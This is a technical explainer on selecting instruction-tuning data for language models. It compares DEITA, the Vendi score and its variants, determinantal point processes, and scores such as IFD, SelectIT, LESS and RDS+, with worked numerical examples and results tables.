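| D | Write and test a function that merges two sorted lists | 3.5 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 0.55 | Selected |
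| E | Name the capital of France | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 | – | Not reached |

DEITA selects A first because there is nothing to compare it with. It skips B, which has the second-highest product but is almost a copy of A. It then selects C and D, which differ enough from the examples already selected, and D fills the budget. Selecting by the product alone would have given A, B and C.

### Distance or similarity?

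The paper states the rule differently. Liu and colleagues define d as the cosine distance between a candidate and its nearest selected neighbour, and admit the candidate if d is below 0.9. Read literally, this rule would do the opposite of what they intend. It would admit B, which has a similarity of 0.96 to A and so a distance of only 0.04, and reject a request at a distance of 0.95, which has almost nothing in common with the selected examples. The rule makes sense only if d is a similarity, and the worked example above uses it that way.

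The documentation for the Deita toolkit (2023) lists a default threshold of 0.9 and a default "distance metric" called cosine, which fits either reading.

The ambiguity matters in practice because other programmers have had to choose an interpretation. Argilla's *DeitaFiltering*, part of a software library for building datasets, uses a true distance and keeps an example only if it is at least 0.9 from its nearest neighbour. Few examples in a real pool would meet this condition, which requires a similarity of at most 0.1. *DeitaFiltering* also looks for the nearest neighbour in the whole pool instead of the selected set, so it discards both examples in a pair of near-copies, whereas Repr Filter keeps the better one.

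The documentation's example shows this with three items, whose products are 0.25, 0.36 and 0.49, and a budget of one. The two best items have a similarity of about 0.75, so the program drops both and returns the worst. Repr Filter would have taken the best item. Argilla's tutorial on DEITA sets the threshold to 0.04 instead of 0.9. A distance of 0.04 corresponds to a similarity of 0.96, which is close to what the original rule must have meant. Anyone who selects data with a ready-made version of DEITA should check whether its threshold is a distance or a similarity.

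### Testing each score separately

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on two pools. The strong pool combines about 300,000 examples from ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM, which developers had used to train the best open models of the time. The weak pool has 100,000 examples from Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and FLAN 2022, with more repetition and more poor answers. For each score, they fine-tuned LLaMA-1 13B on the top 6,000 examples and evaluated the resulting model on MT-Bench.

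| Selected by | Strong pool | Weak pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest instructions | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Highest IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Most tags (InsTag) | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| Evol Complexity | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Evol Quality | 6.19 | 5.67 |

InsTag uses a trained model to label the topics and intentions in an instruction, and measures the instruction's complexity by the number of labels.

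Evol Complexity beat random selection by 0.43 points on the strong pool and 0.64 on the weak one. Evol Quality beat it by 0.35 and 0.74. Evol Quality helped more on the weak pool, as one would expect, since that pool has more bad responses to avoid. Apart from one very simple rule, these were the only scores that clearly improved on random selection in both pools.

Picking the longest responses scored 5.65 on the weak pool, nearly the same as Evol Quality's 5.67. On the strong pool it was 0.25 points behind Evol Quality and 0.10 ahead of random selection. Evol Quality therefore adds something beyond length when most responses are already decent, but on poor data its advantage over random selection could come almost entirely from length. Picking the longest instructions scored 4.00 on the weak pool, well below random selection, so Evol Complexity must measure more than the number of words.

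IFD did no better than a random sample on the strong pool and far worse on the weak one. The weak-pool result is hard to reconcile with that of Li and colleagues, whose IFD selection clearly beat random selection from Alpaca, the source of half of that pool. Liu and colleagues do not explain it. Very short responses, which were the problem with perplexity, are a less likely cause here because IFD partly corrects for them. The failure may depend on what the other half of the pool contained or on how the researchers computed the score. The two groups also used different base models and tests.

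Liu's group also compared their scorers with direct grading by ChatGPT. To limit the cost, they had ChatGPT grade only a random 50,000 examples from each pool, again selecting 6,000. Another method, Instruction Node, has ChatGPT convert each instruction into a tree of its parts and counts the nodes.

| Selected from 50,000 examples by | Strong pool | Weak pool |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grading of difficulty | 5.16 | 4.87 |
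| Instruction Node | 5.65 | 4.82 |
| Evol Complexity | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| Direct grading of accuracy | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Evol Quality | 5.85 | 5.29 |

The trained scorers beat direct grading in every comparison, which supports the decision to grade versions side by side. But on the strong pool, neither scorer improved on a random sample's score of 5.84 when choosing from only 50,000 examples, and Evol Complexity did slightly worse. Selecting 6,000 examples keeps 12% of a pool of 50,000 but only 2% of a pool of 300,000. It seems that in good data only the very top of the ranking is better than average, so the scorers need a large pool to be useful. Their main advantage over ChatGPT may be that they are cheap enough to run on all of it.

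### The diversity test and the second random baseline

To keep complexity and quality from affecting their test of Repr Filter, the researchers first restricted each pool to examples whose product of complexity and quality was within 2 points of the pool's average. They then selected 6,000 of the remaining examples using Repr Filter, random sampling or InsTag's diversity rule, which admits an example only if it adds a new tag.

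| Selected by | Strong pool | Weak pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 5.82 | 4.34 |
| InsTag diversity | 6.10 | 4.46 |
| Repr Filter | 6.17 | 4.68 |

Repr Filter beat random selection by about a third of a point on both pools. But in the study's other tables, random selection from the weak pool scored 4.93, higher than Repr Filter's 4.68 here.

There are two random results because of the restriction. The 4.93 comes from a sample of the entire weak pool, and the 4.34 from a sample of its near-average examples. The restriction removes both the worst and the best examples, and if the best help more than the worst hurt, the trained model gets weaker. On the strong pool, where examples differ less in quality, the restriction made almost no difference (5.84 against 5.82).

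Chance could also explain some of the gap. Liu and colleagues report one score per method, with no repeated samples, so we can't tell how much of the 0.59 points comes from the restriction and how much from the random draw. Small gains in these tables are therefore weak evidence. On the strong pool, IFD beat random selection by 0.07 points and instruction length beat it by 0.05. On the weak pool, the number of tags beat random selection by 0.05 and InsTag's diversity rule beat it by 0.12. A second random sample might have reversed any of these results. Evol Complexity and Evol Quality have larger margins and lead on both pools, so their results are more credible, but measuring the size of their gains would still require repeated runs.

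The researchers also varied the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 and compared two sources of embeddings. With embeddings from LLaMA-1 13B, the model they were about to train, the filter did much better than the baseline at every threshold. With embeddings from E5-Large-V2, a model built for embedding text, the results dropped sharply when the threshold changed. Liu and colleagues suspect that embeddings from the model being trained reflect both the meaning of the text and other properties of the data that matter for its later training.

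### The finished models

The final models were trained on examples that the full method selected from the strong pool. With 6,000 examples, the LLaMA-1 13B model scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, against 6.27 for Evol Complexity alone and 5.84 for a random sample. Among other selection methods, InsTag's full method scored 6.09, and AlpaGasus, which keeps the examples that ChatGPT grades highest, scored 5.61, although cost limited it to a pool of 50,000. A model trained on LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples scored 4.29, but with a sixth of the data.

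The next table compares DEITA with random selection when each picks 10,000 examples. The last column is the average score on four multiple-choice tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models: ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA.

| Base model | Selection | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Leaderboard average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 13B | Random | 6.03 | 71.52 | 60.14 |
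| LLaMA-1 13B | DEITA | 6.60 | 78.01 | 64.27 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | Random | 5.78 | 65.19 | 61.32 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | DEITA | 6.79 | 81.09 | 62.71 |
| Mistral-7B | Random | 5.89 | 56.90 | 61.72 |
| Mistral-7B | DEITA | 7.32 | 81.67 | 64.00 |

On MT-Bench, DEITA's lead ranges from 0.57 points with LLaMA-1 to 1.43 with Mistral. In the controlled tests on the same pool, the largest lead from any single score was 0.43. On Mistral, the biggest improvements were in coding, maths and reasoning. The AlpacaEval gains are also large, but they were measured on the 2023 version, which had no length correction, and DEITA tends to select long responses and conversations. Random selection also gave inconsistent results. With LLaMA-1, going from 6,000 to 10,000 random examples raised the MT-Bench score from 5.84 to 6.03 but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 73.91% to 71.52%.

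DEITA's gains in the leaderboard average were uneven across benchmarks. With LLaMA-2, DEITA did worse than random selection on ARC and HellaSwag and equalled it on MMLU, so the whole gain came from TruthfulQA, which rose from 44.84 to 54.57. With LLaMA-1, TruthfulQA fell, and most of the gain came from MMLU, which rose from 47.35 to 60.60. Such a large change is surprising because instruction tuning usually barely affects MMLU, and it did not recur with LLaMA-2.

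DEITA's models also performed about as well as models trained on much more data. Vicuna-13B v1.3, trained on 125,000 conversations, scored 6.39 on MT-Bench, below the 6.60 of the DEITA model with the same base, but it won more often on AlpacaEval (82.11%). Liu and colleagues took a Mistral model trained on 6,000 DEITA examples and trained it further with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 10,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. It reached 7.55 on MT-Bench and 90.06% on AlpacaEval. Zephyr, a Mistral model trained on 200,000 examples and 60,000 pairs, reached 7.34 and 90.60%.

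Four colleagues of the researchers compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred DEITA's LLaMA-1 model to the one trained on random data in 34% of cases, preferred the random-data model in 23%, and saw no significant difference in 43%. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven almost one time in five, though Liu et al. call this a significant advantage. Against Vicuna, the split was nearly even, at 12% to 11%, with 77% ties.

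### When more selected data hurts

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of examples selected. A model trained on 3,000 DEITA examples did about as well as one trained on all 300,000. Scores improved for a while as the set grew, and with LLaMA-1 the 10,000-example model was still ahead of the 6,000-example one, but performance declined with larger sets. They conclude that even a strong pool contains only a limited amount of good data for instruction tuning.

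A larger budget adds lower-ranked examples until the selection is the full pool. Since a small selection had beaten the full pool, performance had to decline at some point as the budget grew. The experiment showed that performance peaked early, at a small fraction of the pool. DEITA's scores don't show where the peak lies for a new pool or model, so finding it takes several training runs at different budgets.

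## What does the Vendi score measure?

The Vendi score measures how varied a set of items is. DEITA's Repr Filter keeps near-copies out of a set by comparing each candidate with its nearest neighbour, but it doesn't measure how varied the finished set is. Friedman and Dieng (2023) took the idea from ecology and proposed the score in *The Vendi Score* for images, molecules and text.

Ecologists describe the diversity of a forest by its effective number of species, which is the number of equally common species that would give the same diversity. Ten equally common species count as 10. If 90% of the trees are oaks and 10% are birches, the effective number is only 1.38 because nearly every tree is an oak. The calculation takes the Shannon entropy of the shares, −(0.9 · ln 0.9 + 0.1 · ln 0.1) = 0.325, and exponentiates it. Perplexity is likewise the exponential of the average loss.

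The Vendi score starts from the similarities between examples. Nobody has sorted instruction data into kinds, as biologists sort organisms into species, and two examples can be partly alike.

### From similarities to one number

For a set of n items, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 when it compares an item with itself. For text, this is usually the cosine similarity between embeddings.
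2. Write the similarities of all pairs into a table K with n rows and n columns, and divide every entry by n.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of K/n, which are n numbers λ₁ to λₙ.
4. Exponentiate their Shannon entropy, counting 0 · ln 0 as 0:

Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ))

The eigenvalues take the place of the species' shares. Each text can be represented as an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of its embedding. The first eigenvalue corresponds to the direction that the arrows follow most closely overall, the second to the direction at right angles to it that they follow most closely, and so on. Each eigenvalue is the share of the arrows' total squared length that falls along its direction, so the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1. If all the arrows point the same way, one direction has the whole share and the score is 1. If n arrows are all at right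 angles to one another, n directions have a share of 1/n each and the score is n.

The Vendi score is the exponential of an entropy of eigenvalues, which physicists call the von Neumann entropy and use to describe quantum systems. "Vendi" is short for von Neumann diversity.

### Cases worked by hand

Two items with similarity s have the eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The larger eigenvalue belongs to the direction midway between the two arrows, which represents what the items have in common. The smaller one belongs to the direction in which they differ.

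| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

If two of three items are identical and the third is unrelated, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89. Removing the duplicate raises the score to 2. With a hundred identical items and one unrelated item, the score is 1.06.

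With the invented embeddings from the first section, the two questions about the capital of France and the request for a haiku have a score of 1.82, close to the 1.89 of the three-item case. The two questions are not identical, which raises the score, but the haiku request has some similarity to both of them (0.22 and 0.35), which lowers it by more.

### Formal properties

Friedman and Dieng prove that the score lies between 1, when all items are identical, and n, when every pair has a similarity of 0. They also prove that the order of the items doesn't affect the score, and that merging identical items into one leaves it unchanged if the merged item keeps their combined weight. For example, 90 copies of one text and 10 of another score the same as two texts with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

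The fourth property is that when groups have nothing in common, the score of the combined set depends only on the groups' own scores and their relative sizes. Suppose a group of maths problems scores 50 and a group of poems scores 20. Combined in equal numbers, they score 63. If poems make up 90% of the combined set, it scores 30.

The Vendi score can fall when two items move further apart and no other pair moves closer, although readers might expect diversity to rise. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, call the expected property monotonicity and give a counterexample with three arrows in a plane. The second arrow is 0.6 radians from the first, and the third is 1.4 radians beyond the second. Turning the third arrow another 0.1 radians away from both lowers the Vendi score from 1.941 to 1.916. The score falls because cosine similarity becomes negative beyond a right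 angle, while the eigenvalues depend only on the line along which an arrow lies and not on which way it points. Two exactly opposite arrows therefore score 1, the same as two identical arrows.

The Vendi score can also fall as points move apart when no similarity is negative. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (Ban, Roh et al., 2026) gives an example with a Gaussian similarity, which falls from 1 towards 0 as distance grows and is never negative. One point stays at a distance of 1 from each of two others while the distance between those two grows from 1.76 to 1.99. The score drops from about 2.294 to 2.288 because, as the triangle flattens, the first point ends up almost midway between the others, where it adds little.

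The score can also fall when a distinct item replaces a duplicate. In another of Ban's examples, two points are at 0 and two at 0.5 on a line, and moving one of the points at 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the score. That result is easier to defend, because the new point lies between the others and the set is less spread out. *PLDiv* (2026), which compares several diversity measures, also lists monotonicity among the properties the Vendi score lacks. The two monotonicity failures above are small, at 1.3% and 0.3%, so they are a reason to distrust tiny differences between sets but not large ones.

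Ban and colleagues propose a replacement that has both missing properties, and an algorithm that approximates it in time proportional to the number of items. They tested it on constructed point sets and image embeddings, but not on choosing training data.

### Cost and the smaller matrix

Computing the eigenvalues of an n-by-n matrix takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the set multiplies the work by eight. When the similarity is the cosine of embeddings, a smaller matrix can be used instead. Let X be the matrix with one embedding per row, each scaled to length 1, and let d be the number of entries in an embedding. Then K = XXᵀ, and the d-by-d matrix XᵀX/n has the same non-zero eigenvalues as K/n. (Friedman and Dieng's text swaps the two products by mistake.) The work is then proportional to d²n. For 6,000 texts with embeddings of 768 entries, the matrix shrinks from 36 million numbers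 to about 590,000.

For the France and haiku texts, the small matrix is two-by-two, and its eigenvalues are 0.711 and 0.289. The three-by-three similarity table has the same two eigenvalues and a third equal to zero.

The shortcut also shows that a set has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, so its score cannot exceed d, however many texts it contains. Friedman and Dieng used image embeddings with 2,048 entries and note that the highest possible score was therefore 2,048.

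### Orders: how much rare items count

The ordinary Vendi score is one of a family. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, add a number q, the order, which sets the weight of rare items:

Vendi score of order q = (λ₁^q + … + λₙ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The sum runs over the non-zero eigenvalues. At q = 1 the formula divides by zero, but its limit is the ordinary score. As q goes to infinity, the limit is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

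Suppose a pool contains only copies of three unrelated texts, which make up 90%, 9% and 1% of it. Pasarkar and Dieng prove that the eigenvalues then equal these shares.

| Order q | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.22 |
| Infinite | 1.11 |

The score gives the rare texts nearly as much weight as the common one at low orders q, and it depends only on the largest group at infinite order. It never rises as q increases.

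A very low order is good for detecting a rare kind of task in a pool only when the items within each kind are nearly identical. Pasarkar and Dieng simulated a molecule that spends about 1% of its time in one shape, and compared the scores with and without the samples of that shape. The difference was clear at orders 0.5 and 1 but small at the extremes. When samples of the common shapes vary a lot, they contribute many small eigenvalues, which hide the rare shape at q = 0.1. Instruction data resembles the molecule more than the pool of copies, since hardly any two texts are the same.

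Pasarkar and Dieng recommend the infinite order for detecting duplicates. Among the 40 image generators they compared, those with high scores at infinite order seemed to copy their training images, and they interpret a high score as a sign of duplicates. But a large block of copies enlarges the biggest eigenvalue, which lowers the score, so the correlation probably has another cause.

The order 2 score can be computed without eigenvalues, because it equals 1 divided by the average squared similarity over all pairs, including each item with itself. Two items with a similarity of 0.5 score 1/0.625 = 1.6, compared with 1.75 at order 1. Order 2 also satisfies monotonicity as long as no similarity is negative.

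### Adding quality

In *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, Nguyen and Dieng (2024) multiply a set's Vendi score by the average of the quality scores that the user supplies for each item. A set with an average quality of 0.9 and a Vendi score of 10 gets 9, and a set with an average quality of 0.5 and a Vendi score of 20 gets 10.

They first considered building quality into the similarity table by multiplying each entry by the quality scores of the two items. This fails because the eigenvalues must then be rescaled to add up to 1. For example, two unrelated items of quality 1 have a score of 2. If one improves to quality 3, the rescaled eigenvalues become 0.9 and 0.1, and the score drops to 1.38. Doubling the quality of every item would not change the score.

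Multiplying by the average avoids this, but the result depends on where the quality scale starts. Suppose set A has an average grade of 5 and a Vendi score of 100, while set B has an average grade of 3 and a Vendi score of 180. B has the higher product, 540 to 500. If the scale started one point lower, A would have the higher product, 400 to 360. DEITA's trained scorers grade from 1 to 6, and the choice of 1 for the lowest grade is arbitrary. Nguyen and Dieng tested their score in searches for drugs and materials and in reinforcement learning, where the quality was often a probability and so had a natural zero.

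### What the score cannot tell

Without such a weight, the score does not depend on correctness. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can get a high score and recommend also using a quality measure. For instruction data the problem can be worse, because people often embed only the instruction, so replacing every response with the same word would not change the score. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026), for example, computes its Vendi baseline from the prompts alone.

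The score also depends heavily on the similarity function, so scores from different embedding models are not comparable. For the same 100 texts, the score is 63 if the embedding model gives every pair a similarity of 0.2, 19 if it gives every pair 0.5, and 4 if it gives every pair 0.8.

Different similarity functions can reverse a ranking. Friedman and Dieng scored samples of 500 Amazon reviews for each star rating. Five-star reviews were the most diverse under a similarity that counts shared word sequences, but the least diverse under SimCSE, a model that embeds sentences by meaning, perhaps because they all express the same strong approval. The score can't determine which kind of variety matters for training data, so the person choosing the data has to decide.

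Vendi scores are also hard to compare across sets of different sizes. A set of 100 items cannot score above 100, so a larger set from the same source will usually score higher. Dividing by the number of items doesn't help. Ten unrelated texts score 10 whether the set has 10 copies of each or 100, so the divided score would be 0.1 or 0.01.

Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, measured how large a sample has to be before its score stops growing. With cosine similarity and 768-dimensional embeddings, the score of a sample of photographs had almost stopped growing at 5,000 images. With a Gaussian similarity it was still growing considerably at 20,000, about the largest size for which people usually compute it. Because the score depends on sample size, a simple remedy is to compare only sets of equal size. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring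 Data Diversity with Embeddings*, gave every dataset 10,000 items when they tested the Vendi score and 20 other measures.

### Selecting with a score for whole sets

A set-level score can still guide the choice of examples. The easiest way is to build several candidate sets of equal size and keep the one with the highest score. Drawing the candidates at random achieves little, because random subsets of the same size all have very similar scores (Bilmes, Bhatt and Das, 2026, *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*).

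Greedy addition builds the set one item at a time, always adding the item that raises the Vendi score most. In the example of DEITA's procedure, the selected set begins with A, the meal plan for a diabetic runner. Adding B, the nearly identical plan for a cyclist, would give a score of 1.10, and adding C, the proof about √2, would give 1.88. Greedy addition therefore adds C, as Repr Filter did, but it needs no threshold. It does not account for complexity or quality unless the score is quality-weighted.

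Bilmes and colleagues show that the logarithm of the Vendi score is submodular, meaning that an item adds no more to a set than to any smaller set within it. If a submodular function never falls when an item joins the set, greedy addition reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Bilmes and colleagues apply this guarantee to the Vendi score, but the ordinary score can fall, as it does from 2 to 1.89 when a copy joins two unrelated items. The guarantee is also for the logarithm of the score. If the best possible set scores 1,000, a set with 63% of its logarithm scores only about 79. Nguyen and Dieng, who use greedy addition for the quality-weighted score, prove no guarantee but report that it works well in practice.

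Choosing 6,000 examples greedily from a pool of 300,000 requires evaluating about 1.8 billion candidate additions. Bilmes and colleagues found a way to update the eigenvalues when an item is added instead of recomputing them, and report an average speed-up of about 35,000 times. This made it possible to maximise the score directly on collections as large as ImageNet, a standard set of more than a million photographs.

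Swapping is an alternative that takes less computation. *Training-Aware Target Coverage* starts from a complete set and runs 32 rounds. In each round it tries 256 single-item swaps and accepts the one that raises the Vendi score most. It uses the same procedure for G-Vendi, the Vendi score computed on loss gradients instead of text embeddings. At most 32 items can change, so a large set stays close to the starting set.

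The set-level score can also be used to rank single items. *The Vendiscope* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2025) gives each item a weight and adjusts the weights to make the weighted Vendi score as high as possible. For two identical items and one unrelated item, weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 raise the score from 1.89 to 2. Rare items end up with high weights and common ones with low weights. In a set of about 250 million protein sequences, the method identified over 200 million near-duplicates, but the proteins with the highest weights were mostly uncharacterised or biologically unrealistic. In a pool of instruction data, garbled or mislabelled examples could also get high weights.

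### Determinantal point processes

An older tool for choosing varied subsets is the determinantal point process (DPP). It assigns each possible subset a probability proportional to the determinant of its similarity table, which is the product of the table's eigenvalues. The determinant is also the squared volume that the items' vectors span. For two items with similarity s, it is 1 − s², so it is 1 for unrelated items, 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5, 0.19 at 0.9 and 0 for copies.

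Bilmes and colleagues show that the Vendi score and the DPP belong to the same mathematical family. Both apply a function to each eigenvalue λ and add up the results. The DPP's log-determinant sums ln λ, which goes to minus infinity as λ approaches zero, while the Vendi score uses λ ln λ, which goes to zero. One exact copy therefore makes the determinant zero, whatever else the set contains. The set with two identical items and one unrelated item has a determinant of 0 but a Vendi score of 1.89.

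The determinant works well for finding a small set with no repetition. It also handles quality more easily, because multiplying an item's arrow by its quality score directly enlarges the volume. But it has the same monotonicity flaw. In one of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's examples, raising the similarity of two items from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312.

The determinant is often useless as a measure for a large training set. With cosine similarity, the similarity matrix has zero eigenvalues whenever the set has more items than the embedding has entries, so its determinant is zero. Any set of 6,000 examples with 768-entry embeddings would have a determinant of zero, but its Vendi score could be anywhere from 1 to 768.

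## What other scores are used, and what does each one pick?

Researchers regularly compare IFD, DEITA and the Vendi score with eight other methods. Some use grades or tags from a language model, and others use token counts or the model's loss. Two compare each candidate example with samples of the model's intended task. The scores often select different examples, and computing some of them takes longer than training on the whole pool.

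### Grades and tags from a stronger model

AlpaGasus has ChatGPT grade every example from 1 to 5 and keeps those with the highest grades. A 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues describes a fixed prompt that names a criterion, such as helpfulness or accuracy. The grades do not depend on the model being trained, so a pool needs grading only once. However, with only five grades for 52,000 examples, thousands tie, so AlpaGasus uses a threshold instead of selecting an exact number of examples. DEITA reports that grades also bunched together when ChatGPT graded instructions one at a time.

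InsTag originally used ChatGPT to tag instructions by topic and intention. A request to plan meals for a diabetic runner on a budget might get the tags "meal planning", "diabetes", "sports nutrition" and "budgeting". The full method starts with the instructions that have the most tags and keeps only those that add a new tag.

The number of distinct tags limits how many examples this rule can select in one pass. *MADS* (2026) puts the tag vocabulary at about 6,600. *MIG* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran InsTag's released tagging model on Tulu 3, a pool of 939,000 examples, and had 9,471 tags after dropping rare ones and 6,738 after merging near-synonyms. One pass through the pool can therefore select at most 6,738 examples that each add a new tag. Selecting 50,000 examples would take at least eight passes, each starting with an empty list of tags.

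### Length and perplexity

The score that takes the least compute is the number of tokens in the response. The simplest method picks the longest responses in the pool. Xia and colleagues first group the pool into clusters, then take the longest examples from each cluster, with the number taken proportional to the cluster's size, so that one wordy kind of text cannot fill the set.

Perplexity selection ranks examples by the base model's loss. Top perplexity takes the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that a model learns most from what it predicts worst. Middle perplexity takes examples from the middle of the ranking, which avoids both garbled text and text the model already predicts well.

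A score can favour short or long responses depending on whether it averages or sums the loss over tokens. The average favours short responses, as the DEITA experiments showed. Xia and colleagues also tested a cross-entropy score, which sums the loss over all tokens. Suppose a three-token response has a loss of 2 per token and a 300-token response has a loss of 0.8 per token. The short response has the higher average, but the totals are 6 and 240. In their experiments, cross-entropy favoured long responses and did not favour any particular kind of instruction, so it selected simple instructions with long answers.

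### The model's rating and its confidence

SelectIT asks a base model to rate each example from 1 to 5 and looks at the probability of each grade as the next token. It multiplies the most likely grade by the average gap between that grade's probability and those of the other four. Because the five probabilities add up to 1, the formula simplifies to

score = r · (5p − 1) / 4

where r is the most likely grade and p is its probability. The factor (5p − 1)/4 is a measure of confidence, which is 0 when all five grades are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. The table applies the formula to three invented examples, and the last column shows the probability-weighted average that DEITA would use instead.

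| Probabilities of grades 1 to 5 | Most likely grade | Confidence | SelectIT score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 | 4 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.90, 0.03, 0.02 | 3 | 0.88 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.35, 0.25 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 3.65 |

SelectIT ranks the confident 3 above the fairly confident 4. The hesitant 4 comes last, and it would also rank below an example that the model was certain deserved a 1, which would score 1.00. The weighted average puts the hesitant 4 close to the top. Both methods use the same probabilities, but SelectIT counts the model's uncertainty against the example.

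SelectIT takes two further steps to make the rating more stable. It repeats the rating with several rewordings of the prompt and divides the average score by 1 + α · (standard deviation), where α sets the size of the penalty, so an example scores lower if its rating depends on the wording. It can then combine the scores from several models, weighting each by its number of parameters. When Xia and colleagues combined Qwen2 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the larger one had about 82% of the weight. They skipped this step for Llama 3 because the only other model in the family had 70 billion parameters and scoring with it would have taken too long.

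### Usefulness as a demonstration

NUGGETS scores a candidate training example, before any training, by how much it helps the model when placed in the prompt as a demonstration. It measures how well the model does on a varied set of tasks, called the anchor set, first without help and then with the candidate in front of each task. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* calls the result of this comparison the "golden score". The method assumes that an example that helps as a demonstration will also help as training data.

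NUGGETS and IFD are likely to disagree, because the same paper found that hard examples make unreliable demonstrations. NUGGETS is very slow because it tests every candidate on the whole anchor set. A million candidates and 1,000 anchor tasks would require a billion runs of the model. Xia and colleagues dropped NUGGETS from their comparison because it would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 A100 GPUs.

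### Scores that start from a target task

LESS and RDS+ need a query set, which is a few examples of the task the finished model should do. They rank the pool by similarity to those examples, so the same programming exercise can rank near the top for one query set and near the bottom for another.

LESS compares gradients. The gradient of an example is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives how fast the loss on the example would change if that weight changed. Write g(x) for the gradient of a training example x and g(q) for that of a query q. A small training step on x moves the weights by −η · g(x), where η is the step size. The loss on the query then changes by approximately

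−η · (g(q) · g(x))

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on x lowers the loss on q. If they point in opposite directions, training on x raises it. With g(q) = (2, 1), a candidate with the gradient (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.95 and should help, while one with (−1, 1) has −0.32 and should hurt.

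The full method has four steps:

1. Train the model briefly on a small part of the pool and save several checkpoints. This uses LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so the gradients are much shorter.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of every candidate and every query, and compress them with a random projection.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between each query's gradient and the update that the training algorithm, Adam, would make for each candidate. Combine the results from all checkpoints.
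4. Give each candidate its highest similarity to any query, and select the top candidates.

The original paper, *LESS* (2024), plotted these similarities for three tests. A small group of examples had the highest similarities, after which the values dropped sharply and then declined slowly. Some examples had negative similarities for BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and for TydiQA, which tests question answering in many languages, but none did for MMLU.

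RDS+, from *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), represents each example by averaging the model's last-layer vectors over all its tokens, giving later tokens more weight. In a four-token text, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The model processes text from left to right, so the vector at a later token can reflect more of the text. RDS+ then measures the cosine similarity between each candidate's average vector and each query's.

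Ivison's group tested which parts of an example RDS+ should compare. They used RDS+ to select 10,000 examples for each of seven tests and averaged the trained models' scores. The average was 43.2 when RDS+ compared only prompts, 45.1 when it compared only responses and 46.4 when it compared both. Responses were thus more informative than prompts, even though a response can be just the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

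RDS+ builds the set by cycling through the queries and adding the closest remaining candidate for each. This matters when one set has to serve several tasks. Candidates were consistently more similar to GSM8K's maths problems than to AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, so averaging the scores across tasks would fill the set with maths. With 326,000 selected examples, the average test score was 50.9 for taking turns and 47.9 for averaging.

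Gradient similarity and representation similarity can pick quite different training examples for the same query. In *LESS*, gradient similarity matched one MMLU maths question with a problem of similar difficulty, while an earlier form of representation similarity picked a question that needed no mathematical reasoning. A keyword search picked a slightly harder problem that shared some digits with the query.

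Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, tested whether examples' closeness to the queries predicts how useful they are for training. They sorted a pool into ten groups from closest to farthest and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each. With LESS, the loss on the query set rose steadily with distance. With RDS+, loss and distance were only weakly correlated, and for BBH the farthest group led to the lowest loss. However, the closest group chosen with an ordinary embedding model gave better test results than the closest group chosen by LESS on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss.

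### The scores side by side

| Score | What it scores | What it needs | Depends on the model being trained? | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | One pair | The model itself or a small stand-in such as GPT-2 | Partly | Short requests with long, open-ended answers |
| DEITA | One example, then its similarity to those already selected | Two trained scorers and embeddings | Only through the embeddings | Conversations with many turns |
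| Vendi score | A whole set | Embeddings | Only if the embeddings come from it | Unusual texts, including noise |
| AlpaGasus | One pair | ChatGPT | No | Answers that ChatGPT rates as helpful or accurate |
| InsTag | One instruction, then the new tags it adds | ChatGPT or a trained tagging model | No | Requests with many parts |
| Response length | One response | A token count | No | Essays, stories and long explanations |
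| Top perplexity | One example | The base model | Yes | Very short answers and noise |
| Middle perplexity | One example | The base model | Yes | Text of average predictability |
| SelectIT | One pair | One or more base models | Partly | Examples that get a high and confident rating |
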